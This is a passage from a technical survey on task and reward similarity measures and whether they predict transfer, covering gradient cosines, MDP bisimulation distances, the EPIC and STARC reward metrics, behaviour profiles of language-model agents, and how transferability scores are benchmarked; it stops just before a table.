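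Yao and colleagues tested transfer between every ordered pair of 12 datasets, retraining only the predictor on top of a frozen extractor. Transfer generally got worse as the distance increased. However, one large and varied dataset, PCBA, was among the three best sources for almost every classification target. ImageNet was a similarly good general source in the Fisher experiments.

Sagawa and Kojima (2026) later got less favourable results in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*. They pretrained a model to fill in hidden parts of molecules written as text, saved 16 checkpoints, and measured the distance between the pretraining gradient and the gradient of each of 36 prediction tasks. Across checkpoints, the distance correlated weakly with performance after retraining the head and did not reliably predict performance after full fine-tuning.

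They suggest that the pretraining gradient does not point towards a good solution for the later task. In a two-dimensional projection of the last block's weights, each fine-tuned model stayed close to its starting checkpoint, and its exact position depended on both the checkpoint and the task. The formula may also be partly responsible. If the pretraining gradient becomes much smaller than the task's gradient, the distance approaches 1 / |g_pretraining| for every task. This would fit the finding that the distance changed similarly across tasks.

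Yao and colleagues compared different sources for one target, while Sagawa and Kojima compared stages of a single pretraining run, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. To choose a checkpoint, Sagawa and Kojima recommend measuring performance on a small set of examples from the target task.

### Predicting the result of full training

Two other studies from 2026 tested whether gradient similarity predicts the result of a whole training run. Ge, Qin and colleagues (*OmniTaskonomy*, 2026) used a model that can both produce images and answer questions about them. They first trained it on one of 19 image-producing tasks, such as estimating depth or solving jigsaws, and then on general questions about images. They compared its accuracy with that of a model trained only on the questions.

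Before any of this training, Ge and colleagues computed the cosine between the gradient of each image task and the gradient of each of seven question types. Over the 133 pairs, the cosine had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 with the gain in accuracy. This is similar to the best results for optimal transport when sources and targets both vary, although the tasks and outcomes differ. When they averaged over the 19 sources, the correlation across the seven question types was 0.80. Part of the correlation over pairs may therefore reflect which question types benefit from image training in general. An engineer with a fixed target needs to know which source is best for it, and the cosine may be worse at predicting that.

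In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested the gradients used in LESS. They sorted a pool of instructions into ten bands by distance from the target examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. The loss on the target examples rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest with gradient distances, but not with two distances based on internal representations or text embeddings.

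Task performance was harder to predict than the loss. It fell as gradient distance increased on four of the five targets, but the nearest band by text embedding also outperformed the nearest band by gradient on four of the five, despite a much higher loss. Results were less consistent with newer models and a different pool. Random selection often caught up when the researchers selected more examples, up to 10,000. Gradients unsurprisingly predict the loss better than accuracy, since the derivation only concerns the loss.

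Gradients may be more useful for predicting what a model forgets. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) examined questions whose gradients conflicted with fine-tuning. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters forgot 137 MMLU questions in the third with the strongest conflict and only 4 in the third with the weakest. On medical questions, the numbers were 113 and 37.

### From one step to a whole training run

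The approximation is good for small steps but can fail badly for large ones. In a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss at each step. In the toy model, one step on Task 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss on Task 3 from 0.69 to 0.61. With a learning rate of 1, a step in the same direction lowers the loss on Task 1 to 0.51 but raises it on Task 3 to 0.86, even though the cosine is +1.

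| From Task 1 to | Task 2 (labels swapped) | Task 3 (inputs shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, zero weights | −1 | +1 |
| Cosine, after training on Task 1 | −1 | −0.87 |
| Affinity, learning rate 0.1 | −0.16 | +0.11 |
| Affinity, learning rate 1 | −2.62 | −0.24 |
| Principal-gradient distance, zero weights | 2 | 0 |

Affinity avoids the approximation for a single step by taking the step and measuring the loss afterward. Adding up estimates over many small steps also helps, but it treats their effects as independent. For instance, two copies of the same example receive the same high score, although the second adds little. For this reason, one selection method that Nayak and colleagues tested gives less weight to near-duplicates.

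Similarity also changes during training. The table's second row uses the trained weights from the Fisher example, w = 2 and b = −5. More training on Task 1 would now raise w and move the threshold down from 2.5, away from the middle of Task 3. The cosine for Task 3 therefore falls from +1 to −0.87, even though the classifier still gets every Task 3 answer right.

The usual remedy is to average over several points in training. Fifty and colleagues found that measuring affinity every ten steps worked as well as measuring it every step, but using only the first, middle or last quarter of training gave worse groups. At the start, all tasks seemed to help each other. In the LESS experiments, the average score was 49.3 with four checkpoints and 47.8 with one. Without the initial training it was 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 for random data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)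 cautions that relying on selected checkpoints can still make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling fast, because later gradients are small.

The optimizer matters because Adam rescales the step for each weight. Suppose task A has the gradient (10, 1) and task B has (1, −5). Their inner product is 5, so a plain gradient step on A lowers the loss on B. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, so its step depends on little more than the gradient's sign. Its step on A is then proportional to (1, 1), whose inner product with B's gradient is −4, so the loss on B rises. LESS therefore compares the target's gradient with the step that Adam would take. This improved the average score only slightly, to 50.5 from 49.7 with plain gradients, while signs alone gave 47.8. The learning rate also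 matters. When Fifty and colleagues doubled it, the best task groups changed, and using those groups at the original rate lowered accuracy by between 1.2% and 3.2%.

Researchers do not agree on which layers to compare. Garima and colleagues used only the last layer for CIFAR-10 to save computation. Earlier work on language models favoured the first layer, but *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found that middle attention layers gave better estimates of influence. It also found that combining layers by ranking or voting worked better than averaging their scores. Ge and colleagues chose their layers using two pairs of tasks that pose the same puzzle in different forms. The gradients agreed most in certain normalization weights, especially in early layers, so the team used those weights for the 133 pairs. Choosing layers on separate pairs already known to be related avoids picking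 whichever layer happens to fit the final results.

Noise is a particular problem in reinforcement learning because an agent estimates its gradient from its own attempts, which depend partly on luck in its actions and surroundings. If it rarely reaches a reward, most attempts teach it little. Noise pulls the cosine towards 0. Suppose two tasks are identical, but each estimated gradient contains independent noise three times as long as the true gradient. In a large network, the two noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so the cosine is about 1 / (1 + 3²) = 0.1. Averaging 100 independent estimates for each task reduces the noise to 0.3 times the length of the true gradient and raises the cosine to about 0.92.

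Comparing two independent estimates of the same task's gradient shows how much of an apparent difference between tasks is noise. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise but takes more computation. For agents, one alternative is to compare profiles of their behaviour.

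## Comparing reinforcement learning environments and rewards

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect the data it receives next. An agent that turns left in a maze sees different corridors from one that turns right, whereas a classifier trained on Task 1 receives the same four inputs whatever it answers. Measures built for fixed datasets therefore don't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

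### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- states s, such as positions in a maze,
- actions a, such as turning left,
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′,
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such step,
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

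"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy's return is r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …, where r_t is the reward at step t. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Suppose we record the positions that an untrained agent and a trained agent visit in identical mazes. The optimal transport distance between the two samples would be large, because the untrained agent wanders near the start while the trained one walks to the cheese. Two different mazes could also produce identical samples if the policy never enters the part where they differ.

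*A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides existing measures into those that compare performance and those that compare models, meaning the states, actions, transitions and rewards. Most performance measures are circular, like measured transfer, because they require solving the target task first. Some model-based measures need only samples. One example is compliance, the average probability that the source environment would produce the transitions observed in the target. Compliance depends on the policy that collected the samples. If both environments are fully known, one can compare their states instead, which avoids having to choose a policy.

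### Matching states

In a bisimulation metric, two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. For two environments with the same actions, the distance between a state s in one and a state t in the other is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R_1(s, a) − R_2(t, a)| + γ W_1(P_1(· | s, a), P_2(· | t, a)) ].

W_1 is the Wasserstein distance, which this literature often calls the Kantorovich distance. It uses d itself as the distance between states. This makes the definition circular, but one can compute d by setting every distance to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

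For example, suppose an environment has two states, a hall and a room. The action "go" moves the agent from one to the other, and "stay" keeps it where it is. Staying in the room earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.5. The best policy is to go to the room and stay there. Its return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 from the room and 0.5 × 2 = 1 from the hall.

In a second environment, staying in the room gives a reward of only 0.8. The rewards for staying in the two rooms differ by 0.2, and staying leads back to the same pair of states, so the distance d between the rooms satisfies d = 0.2 + 0.5d, which gives d = 0.4. From the halls, "go" leads to the two rooms with no difference in reward, so the distance between the halls is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The best returns from two states never differ by more than the distance between them. In this example they differ by exactly that distance,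 since the best returns are 2 and 1.6 from the rooms, and 1 and 0.8 from the halls.

Two common methods combine these values into one distance between environments. The Hausdorff distance finds the nearest match for every state and takes the largest of the resulting distances, which is 0.4. The Kantorovich distance gives every state equal weight and finds the transport plan with the smallest average distance, which is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3.

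In a third environment, we swap the effects of the two actions. "Stay" now moves the agent, while "go" keeps it in place and gives a reward of 1 in the room. The formula gives a distance of 1 between the halls and 2 between the rooms. These distances equal the reward the original policy loses, since an agent that starts in the hall keeps choosing "go" and never leaves.

*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) defines a version that compares each action with the nearest action in the other environment, regardless of name, so it can compare environments with different actions. Under this version, the swapped environment is at distance 0 from the original. As with Task 2, this is appropriate if the agent will be retrained, but not if it will be used zero-shot.

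Tao and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the return a policy loses compared with the best one. Suppose an agent treats every state in the target as its nearest match in the source, translates its actions in the same way, and follows a policy that is optimal in the source. Its regret is at most 2 / (1 − γ) times the largest distance between matched states. For the room with a reward of 0.8, the bound is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The original policy is still optimal there, and even the worst possible policy loses only 1.6, so the bound rules out no policy. With γ = 0.95, the multiplier would be 40 instead of 4.

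These distances are symmetric, unlike the signed divergence, and they don't depend on what the states look like. The distance between a maze and the same maze with every wall repainted would be 0, although an agent that navigates by camera might get lost in the repainted one.

### Tests in grid worlds

*Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such distances predict transfer. Agents crossed a grid with random obstacles from one corner to the opposite one. The eight conditions combined two grid sizes (9 by 9 and 13 by 13), two rewards for reaching the goal (1 and 100), and sources with or without random rotations. Each condition had one target and 100 sources.

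The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return of every action in every state. Transfer filled in the target's table with values from matching states in the source. Each agent's score was the number of times it reached the goal in its first 2,500 steps, as a percentage of an optimal agent's total. Copying from the nearest state and matching the actions as well gave 84% to 87% in every condition. An earlier distance that matches only states gave at most 46%, and treating all states as equally distant gave at most 11%.

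The distances between individual states were therefore useful, unlike the overall distances between environments. Ashcraft and colleagues expected a strong negative correlation between distance and performance, but the correlations over all conditions combined ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. Results within single conditions were inconsistent. One combination of distance and transfer method had a correlation of −0.49 on small grids with rotations and +0.17 on large ones.

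The scale of the reward is part of the explanation. Raising the goal's reward from 1 to 100 makes one of the distances much larger but hardly changes transfer, so the distances cluster by condition. The best transfer method also worked well from almost any source, which left little variation to predict. Neither reason explains why the sign changed between two conditions with the same reward. Ashcraft and colleagues suspect that the information is lost when one number replaces the whole table of state distances. They also found that the distances depend on how one describes the environment. For instance, treating a wall as an action that leaves the agent in place gives different distances from omitting that action.

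*A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (Banse, Renganathan and Jungers, 2024) reports a more positive result with a distance that compares the paths a policy takes and ignores rewards. Two paths that first differ at step k are 2^−k apart, so early differences count most. The distance between two environments is the Kantorovich distance between their distributions of paths. If the agent starts in the hall and follows the original policy, its path is the same when the room's reward is 0.8, so the distance is 0. When the actions are swapped, the agent is still in the hall at step 1, where the paths first differ, so the distance is 0.5.

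| Change to the two-state environment | Room pays 0.8 | Actions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff, actions matched by name | 0.4 | 2 |
| Kantorovich, actions matched by name | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Hausdorff, actions matched freely | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kantorovich, actions matched freely | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cantor-Kantorovich, from the hall | 0 | 0.5 |
| Return lost by the original policy, from the hall | 0 | 1 |

The experiment used a 10 by 10 grid in which the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 1/2 and otherwise in one of the other three. The 100 source tasks differed from this target task only in that probability. Banse and colleagues measured jumpstart, the extra reward at the start of learning gained by starting with the source's table. Among sources with a probability below 1/2, they report a strong correlation between distance and jumpstart but give no coefficient. Above 1/2, transfer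 always helped, because the source's policy was also optimal for the target.

This test was much easier than the one with random obstacles. All the sources lay on a single scale, so any measure that grows with the difference in probability would probably have done well, including the difference itself. Ashcraft and colleagues changed the layout, the size and the reward, so their distances had to reflect how much each change mattered relative to the others. The path distance also requires a policy, and Banse and colleagues used each source's optimal policy, which is available only after training on that source.

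### Comparing rewards with EPIC

Rewards can differ without changing what an agent should do, as the goals worth 1 and 100 did. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions for the same states and actions that is unaffected by two such differences. They developed it to check rewards learned from human data. Engineers usually test these rewards by training a policy on them, but this can miss errors. If the user prefers A to B to C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

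One of the two differences is scale, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The other is shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, and designers often make it higher near the goal to guide the agent. In the two-state example, let Φ be 1 in the room and 0 in the hall. Entering the room then earns an extra 0.5, and every later step there reduces the reward by 0.5. Discounted, those reductions add up to 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, which cancels the bonus. In general, all the shaping terms cancel except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect.

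EPIC has three steps.

1. Replace each reward function R with C(R), where

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same C(R).

2. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two results over a sample of transitions. This removes the scale.
3. Calculate the distance √((1 − ρ) / 2).

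The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for a reward and its negative. We can treat the toy tasks as decision problems in which the inputs are states, the answers are actions, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. Tasks 1 and 2 are then at the maximum distance of 1, because any answer that earns the reward in one task fails to earn it in the other.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the EPIC distance with two rewards on a 3 by 3 grid, one of which has a large penalty for falling off a cliff. If the agent always moves as it intends, both rewards lead to the same route. If it sometimes slips, the reward with the penalty favours a safer route. Comparing trained policies on the grid without slipping would show no difference between the rewards, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

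They also prove that the distance limits regret. If an agent follows the optimal policy for R_B and we score it with R_A, its regret is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the reward, and K is large if the sample contains too few of the transitions that the optimal policies go through.

### Why EPIC does not bound the regret that matters

A regret of 5 may be trivial or disastrous, depending on how much the best and worst policies differ. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) therefore measure regret as a share of the range between the best and worst achievable return. They call a distance sound if, for any two rewards, this share is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. They prove that EPIC is not sound, whatever the environment's transitions. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, but it depends on the size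 of the reward, which can be far larger than the range of returns.

For example, suppose two reward functions both add or subtract 100 after every action, depending on a fair coin toss. One also gives 1 for turning left, and the other gives 1 for turning right. No policy can influence the coin, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and an agent trained on one gets the worst possible return under the other. But the coin accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is about 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is only 0.005.

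The remedy is to average each reward over the next states that an action may lead to, using the environment's own transition probabilities. In one version, the standardized reward is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is the next state and V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. One then divides each c(R) by its size and measures the distance between the two results. In the example, averaging removes the coin and leaves two exactly opposite rewards, which are as far apart as possible.

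Skalse and colleagues call such distances standardized reward comparison (STARC) metrics and prove that they are sound. They also prove that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies has a regret of at least another constant times the distance. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The other details of the calculation also mattered, since combining EPIC's first step with a different way of measuring size and distance reduced the correlation to 0.05. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the STARC estimates put five rewards in the expected order, but the values were far off. The estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90 when it should have been 0, compared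 with 1.71 for a reward and its negative. Skalse and colleagues think noise in the samples adds to every estimate.

This remedy makes the distance specific to one environment, whereas EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities. Predicting regret in a new environment requires samples of its transitions. That requirement is reasonable for an engineer who has a simulator of the new environment, but not for one worried about situations nobody has foreseen.

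### The choice of transitions

Both distances depend on which transitions one samples. For example, suppose we extend the toy tasks' rewards to every whole number from 0 to 6, with thresholds of 2.5 for Task 1 and 3.5 for Task 3. The two rewards then differ only at the input 3. Over all seven inputs their correlation is 5/7, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.38. The distance is 0 if we leave out the input 3, and 1 if we sample only that input.

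Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this weakness. In their maze, an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward matches the true one almost everywhere, but is higher near a distant spot on the other side of the wall than at the goal. The table shows the EPIC distance from the true reward, under three ways of collecting transitions, for Mirage and for a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded attempts.

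| Transitions from | Mirage | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acting at random | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| An expert | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.057 |

The random agent rarely reaches the distant spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. The mixture does reach it, because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it off course. An agent trained on Mirage had a return of about −30 under the true reward, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward, so only the mixture was useful for predicting the poor result. Similarly, a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner have a distance of 0 between them if every sampled maze has its cheese in the corner.

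The choice of sample mattered less for rewards that were not designed to cause trouble. Gleave and colleagues compared four rewards learned by different methods, and the distances ranked them in the same order for all three samples. The distances also predicted results in a second maze where the wall had moved. The two rewards at a distance of 0.1 or less led to returns between −5 and −6.3, and the two at 0.4 or more led to returns below −22. However, the closest reward was not the best in the new maze, so the test shows only that the distance can separate good rewards from bad ones.

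### Behaviour profiles of language-model agents

When a language model shops on a website, the task has far too many states to match, and nobody can write down the transition probabilities. *RISED* (Wang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what agents do. It used language models to list 82 behaviours, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating a failed action, from recorded attempts at tasks. Another model reads each new attempt, counts the behaviours in it and marks each as good or bad. The counts from many attempts add up to a profile, and the cosine between two profiles measures their similarity.

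To test whether similarity is related to transfer, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on WebShop, an online shopping environment. Every 25 steps, they compared its behaviour there with its behaviour in three environments it had not trained in: DBBench (database queries), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and AppWorld (tasks that use several apps). They correlated the similarity with the gain in reward since step 25. They also compared gradients in the same way, and repeated the experiment with DBBench as the training environment.

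| Similarity measure | Spearman's rho, trained on WebShop | Spearman's rho, trained on DBBench |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviours | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Good behaviours only | −0.52 | 0.50 |
| Bad behaviours only | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| All behaviours, grouped into 11 skills | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gradients | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Full profiles did better than gradients in both experiments. Grouping behaviours into broad skills weakened the correlation, probably because it makes different environments look alike. For example, WebShop and DBBench both involve using tools in the right format, but agents make different mistakes in them. The negative result for good behaviours is harder to explain. After training on WebShop, the agent tended to improve least in the environments where its good behaviour most resembled its good behaviour in WebShop. This relationship reversed after training on DBBench.

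The correlation of 0.60 pools 19 checkpoints and three environments, but these 57 points are far from independent because neighbouring checkpoints of the same model behave similarly. If one environment had higher similarity and larger gains throughout training, the correlation would be high even if similarity and gains were uncorrelated within each environment.

The profiles also contain information about the reward. The model that tags an attempt is given the attempt's reward and told to list good behaviours for a success and the most frequent mistakes for a failure. As an agent begins to succeed in both WebShop and another environment, both profiles shift from mistakes to good behaviours and become more similar. This may be why the full profile did better on WebShop than either half, since neither half reflects the balance between success and failure. Tagging errors are a smaller concern,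 because the correlations changed by at most 0.06 when Wang and colleagues tagged the same attempts again.

A profile also requires attempts in the target environment at the same checkpoint, and the gain can already be measured from their rewards. The experiment therefore shows an association but doesn't test a forecast, which would mean using profiles from step 25 to predict the gains at step 500. The comparison with gradients may also be somewhat unfair, because gradient estimates are noisy where the agent rarely succeeds.

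Comparing the wording of tasks takes much less work, but it seems to predict little about generalization. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on artificial tasks that combine several services, such as choosing a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. They divided the tasks in each of four outside benchmarks into four groups by how closely the instructions resembled those used in training. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved on average even in the least similar group of every benchmark, and the gains did not consistently increase with similarity.

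How the services were combined seemed to matter more. Yu and colleagues also tested the agents on combinations of familiar services that had never appeared together in training. The larger model's success rate rose by 16 percentage points on these new combinations and by 28 points on combinations from training. The smaller model's rose by 24 and 30 points, respectively. The two sets contained different tasks, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

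## Checking whether a measure predicts transfer

The correlations in the earlier sections are hard to compare because the experiments differ in tasks, models and outcomes. A correlation of 0.6 in one may be weaker evidence than 0.4 in another. Several research groups have tested the measures, mostly transferability scores such as LEEP, LogME and the H-score, and found that small changes to an experiment often change which score predicts transfer best.

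### The validation procedure

1. Fix the outcome and the training budget, such as accuracy after retraining the head for ten epochs on 1,000 target examples.
2. Measure this outcome for a set of source and target pairs, with several random seeds for each.
3. Compute the distance for the same pairs without using those outcomes. If the distance has settings to tune, such as a layer or a weight, tune them on other tasks.
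4. For each target separately, calculate the rank correlation between distance and outcome over the sources.
5. Do the same for trivial baselines: the size of the source dataset, the similarity of the tasks' text, and one fixed ranking of the sources for every target.
6. Repeat the comparison on new targets that played no part in designing or tuning the measure.

The transfer outcome has to be chosen before the distance, because a distance can work when the head is retrained but mislead about zero-shot use, as OTDD does on the toy tasks.

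Correlations should be computed separately for each target because some targets are harder than others. Suppose three sources reach accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92% on an easy target and 50%, 51% and 52% on a hard one. A transferability score gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the easy target and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the hard one. Over all six pairs, the Pearson correlation is 0.95, yet the score ranks the sources in reverse order on both targets, so picking the highest-scoring source would mean picking the worst one each time. The number of classes inflated OTCE's correlation of 0.93 in a similar way.

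A trivial baseline can outperform a distance measure. In the Fisher experiments, always using the general ImageNet network worked better on the species tasks than choosing a network by the symmetric distance.

### Agreement by chance

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders.

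Five sources form 10 pairs and have 120 possible orderings. One ordering matches the true one exactly, four have one pair reversed (τ = 0.8), and nine have two pairs reversed (τ = 0.6). A measure that orders the sources at random therefore reaches 0.8 or more in 5 of 120 cases (4%), and 0.6 or more in 14 of 120 (12%). If researchers try ten such measures, unrelated to each other, on one target, at least one will reach 0.8 about 35% of the time.

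More sources make a lucky result much less likely. With ten sources, a random ordering reaches 0.6 in only 0.8% of cases. More targets also help, but only if they rank the sources differently. If every target ranks them the same way, an ordering that is right by luck for one target is right for all of them, so ten targets provide no more evidence than one.

Most of the studies below use a weighted tau, which gives more weight to pairs that include a top source. The usual weight is 1/r + 1/s, where r and s are the two sources' true positions. With five sources, swapping the first and second lowers the weighted tau to 0.67, while swapping the fourth and fifth lowers it only to 0.90. This suits an engineer who mainly wants the best source. However, a measure that puts the best of five sources first and orders the rest at random has an average weighted tau of 0.58, compared with an average ordinary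 tau of 0.40.

### 715,000 variations of one experiment

Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran 715,000 experiments in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, varying the set of source models, the target dataset and the way of measuring agreement. The first part covered segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image) and used source models with the same design, each trained on one of 17 datasets. The second part covered image classification and used 19 network designs, all trained on ImageNet, with nine target datasets.

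The comparison covers five scores, including two that this report has not yet described. NLEEP replaces the source classifier's labels in LEEP with clusters of the target's features, and GBC measures how much the target's classes overlap in feature space. The table shows how often each score was the best of the five.

| Score | Choosing a source dataset | Choosing a network design |
|---|---|---|
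| LogME | 56% | 17% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% |
| NLEEP | 4% | 73% |

NLEEP was the worst score in the first part and the best in the second, though the second result depended on the measure of success. NLEEP was best in 80% to 93% of those experiments according to three kinds of correlation. But when Agostinelli and colleagues compared only the accuracy of each score's top-ranked candidate, LogME was best in 53% and NLEEP in 30%.

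To see which part of the set-up mattered most, they took pairs of experiments that differed in one part and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the five scores. For segmentation, the average tau was 0.23 when the target changed, 0.53 when the measure of agreement changed and 0.60 when the sources changed. For classification, the averages were 0.62, 0.69 and 0.80. Knowing which score works best on one segmentation dataset is therefore a poor guide to which will work best on another.

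These experiments provide less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would, because they reuse the results of only 443 pairs of source model and target. Any two sets of 11 segmentation sources also share at least six sources, which may partly explain why changing the sources mattered least.

A third test ranked targets by how well they suit a single source model. From each of four large datasets, the researchers drew 100 smaller targets with between 2% and 100% of the classes. The number of classes alone predicted the order of the targets with an average weighted tau of 0.87. The best score, GBC, reached only 0.90, and LogME had −0.78. When every target had half of the classes, GBC fell to 0.54 and LogME rose to 0.46. A test in which the number of classes varies therefore mostly measures how well a score detects that number.

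### One fixed ranking

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined the set-up that many papers on these scores share. It has 11 networks pretrained on ImageNet, seven of which are ResNets or DenseNets of different sizes. The largest, ResNet-152, was the best network on eight of ten targets. The researchers therefore ranked the 11 networks once, based largely on size, and used that ranking for every target without looking at the data. The table compares this ranking's weighted tau with those of the three best scores.

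| Target | Fixed order | LogME | NLEEP | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The fixed order had an unfair advantage, because Singh and colleagues designed it to use a ranking they already knew. A fairer version would derive the order from five targets and test it on the sixth. It would probably still do well, since the ranking changes little between targets. Three other scores did worse than those in the table. GBC, the best score in the test with a single source model, averaged only 0.007.

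Much of the scores' success seems to come from distinguishing large networks from smaller ones. When Singh and colleagues removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, every score fell below 0.6 on every target except DTD and Pets. Only seven networks remained, so these values are also noisier.

They also tested whether a bigger gap in score means a bigger gap in accuracy, which an engineer would need to know before paying to run a larger network. The relationship was weak for most scores. On Pets, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

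### Other pretraining data and medical images

Engineers don't always choose between ImageNet models, and some scores predict transfer less well for networks pretrained on other data. In *Benchmarking Transferability*, Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) also pretrained similar networks on four smaller datasets and tested the scores on up to 11 targets. LogME's average weighted tau was 0.53 for the ImageNet networks and 0.26 for those pretrained on CIFAR-100. The average for ETran, which combines class separation with a check on how familiar the target images are to the network, fell from 0.56 to 0.14. SFDA, another score based on class separation, did about as well for networks pretrained on a dataset of flowers (0.51) as for the ImageNet networks (0.50).

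Kazemi and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no target labels. They train the network briefly on its own predictions and measure how far the weights move. They report that this score was the best of four for two of the five pretraining datasets. One of those two results is doubtful. Their table gives SFDA, another of the four, an average of 0.21 for that dataset, but the ten values being averaged have a mean of 0.32, which would put SFDA first. When only the head was retrained, the new score averaged 0.39 and SFDA 0.37, too small a difference to matter much.

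Transfer is harder to predict for medical images. In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification*, Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues (2024) trained over 20,000 models, covering 15 source datasets, nine network designs and 11 medical targets, and found that existing scores did no better than simple baselines. They also point out that scores based only on a network's current features tend to rank the target's own dataset as the best source, although pretraining on a larger and more varied dataset often works better.

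In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026), Claßen, Sourget and colleagues tested how much the rankings depend on which target images are sampled. They computed seven scores for ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet or one of 12 medical datasets. For one target, a set of breast ultrasound images, they used five random samples, each containing 5% of the training data, or about 27 images. LogME ranked the network pretrained on blood cells first on four of the samples and last on the other. LEEP ranked it last on all five.

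The true ranking was unstable too. On the same target, the network pretrained on colon tissue came second of 12 by accuracy but eleventh by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The test set has only 156 images, too few to produce an order that any measure could reliably predict. The best network classified 88.5% of them correctly and the next four each classified 85.9%, a difference of four images.

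Claßen and colleagues found low agreement between the scores and the true rankings on all eight targets, whether they used accuracy or AUROC. They attribute this to the medical domain. Another possible reason is that all their networks had the same design, so none of the agreement could come from the scores tracking network size.

### Comparing distances on the same job

The studies above mostly compare scores of one kind. *Cascaded Transfer* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) compares distances from several families by using each one to choose the starting weights for a set of models. The researchers had hundreds of related tasks, such as forecasting electricity demand at 500 places around Oxford, and only a few training steps to share among them. Each task had its own linear model, which started from the weights of another task's model and then trained for its share of the steps.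 To choose these starting weights, the researchers linked the tasks into the tree with the smallest total distance.

This tests a distance by its practical benefit, without a correlation. With 500 steps for the 500 electricity tasks, the average error was 1,450 watt-hours with gradient distance, 2,040 with a random tree, and 2,024 when every model started from the same source.

The next table shows how much worse the results were with four other distances than with gradient distance. The first two rows give the increase in error, and the remaining rows give the loss of accuracy in percentage points. A negative number means the other distance did better than gradient distance.

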